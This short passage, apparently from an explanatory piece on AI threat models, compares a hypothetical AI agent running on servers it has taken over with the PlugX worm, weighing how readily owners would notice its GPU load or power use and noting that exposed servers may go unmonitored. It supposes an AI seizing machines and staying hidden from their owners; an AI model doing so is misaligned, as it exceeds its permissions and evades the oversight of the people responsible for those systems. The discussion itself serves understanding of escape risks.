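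The agent could keep its records on the servers it had taken over, but it would then be easier to notice than PlugX. The worm sends a short request and waits, while a large model can keep a computer's graphics chip busy for hours. An owner would probably notice the noise or the electricity bill sooner than a hidden file on a flash drive, although someone who has left a server open to the internet may not be monitoring it closely.
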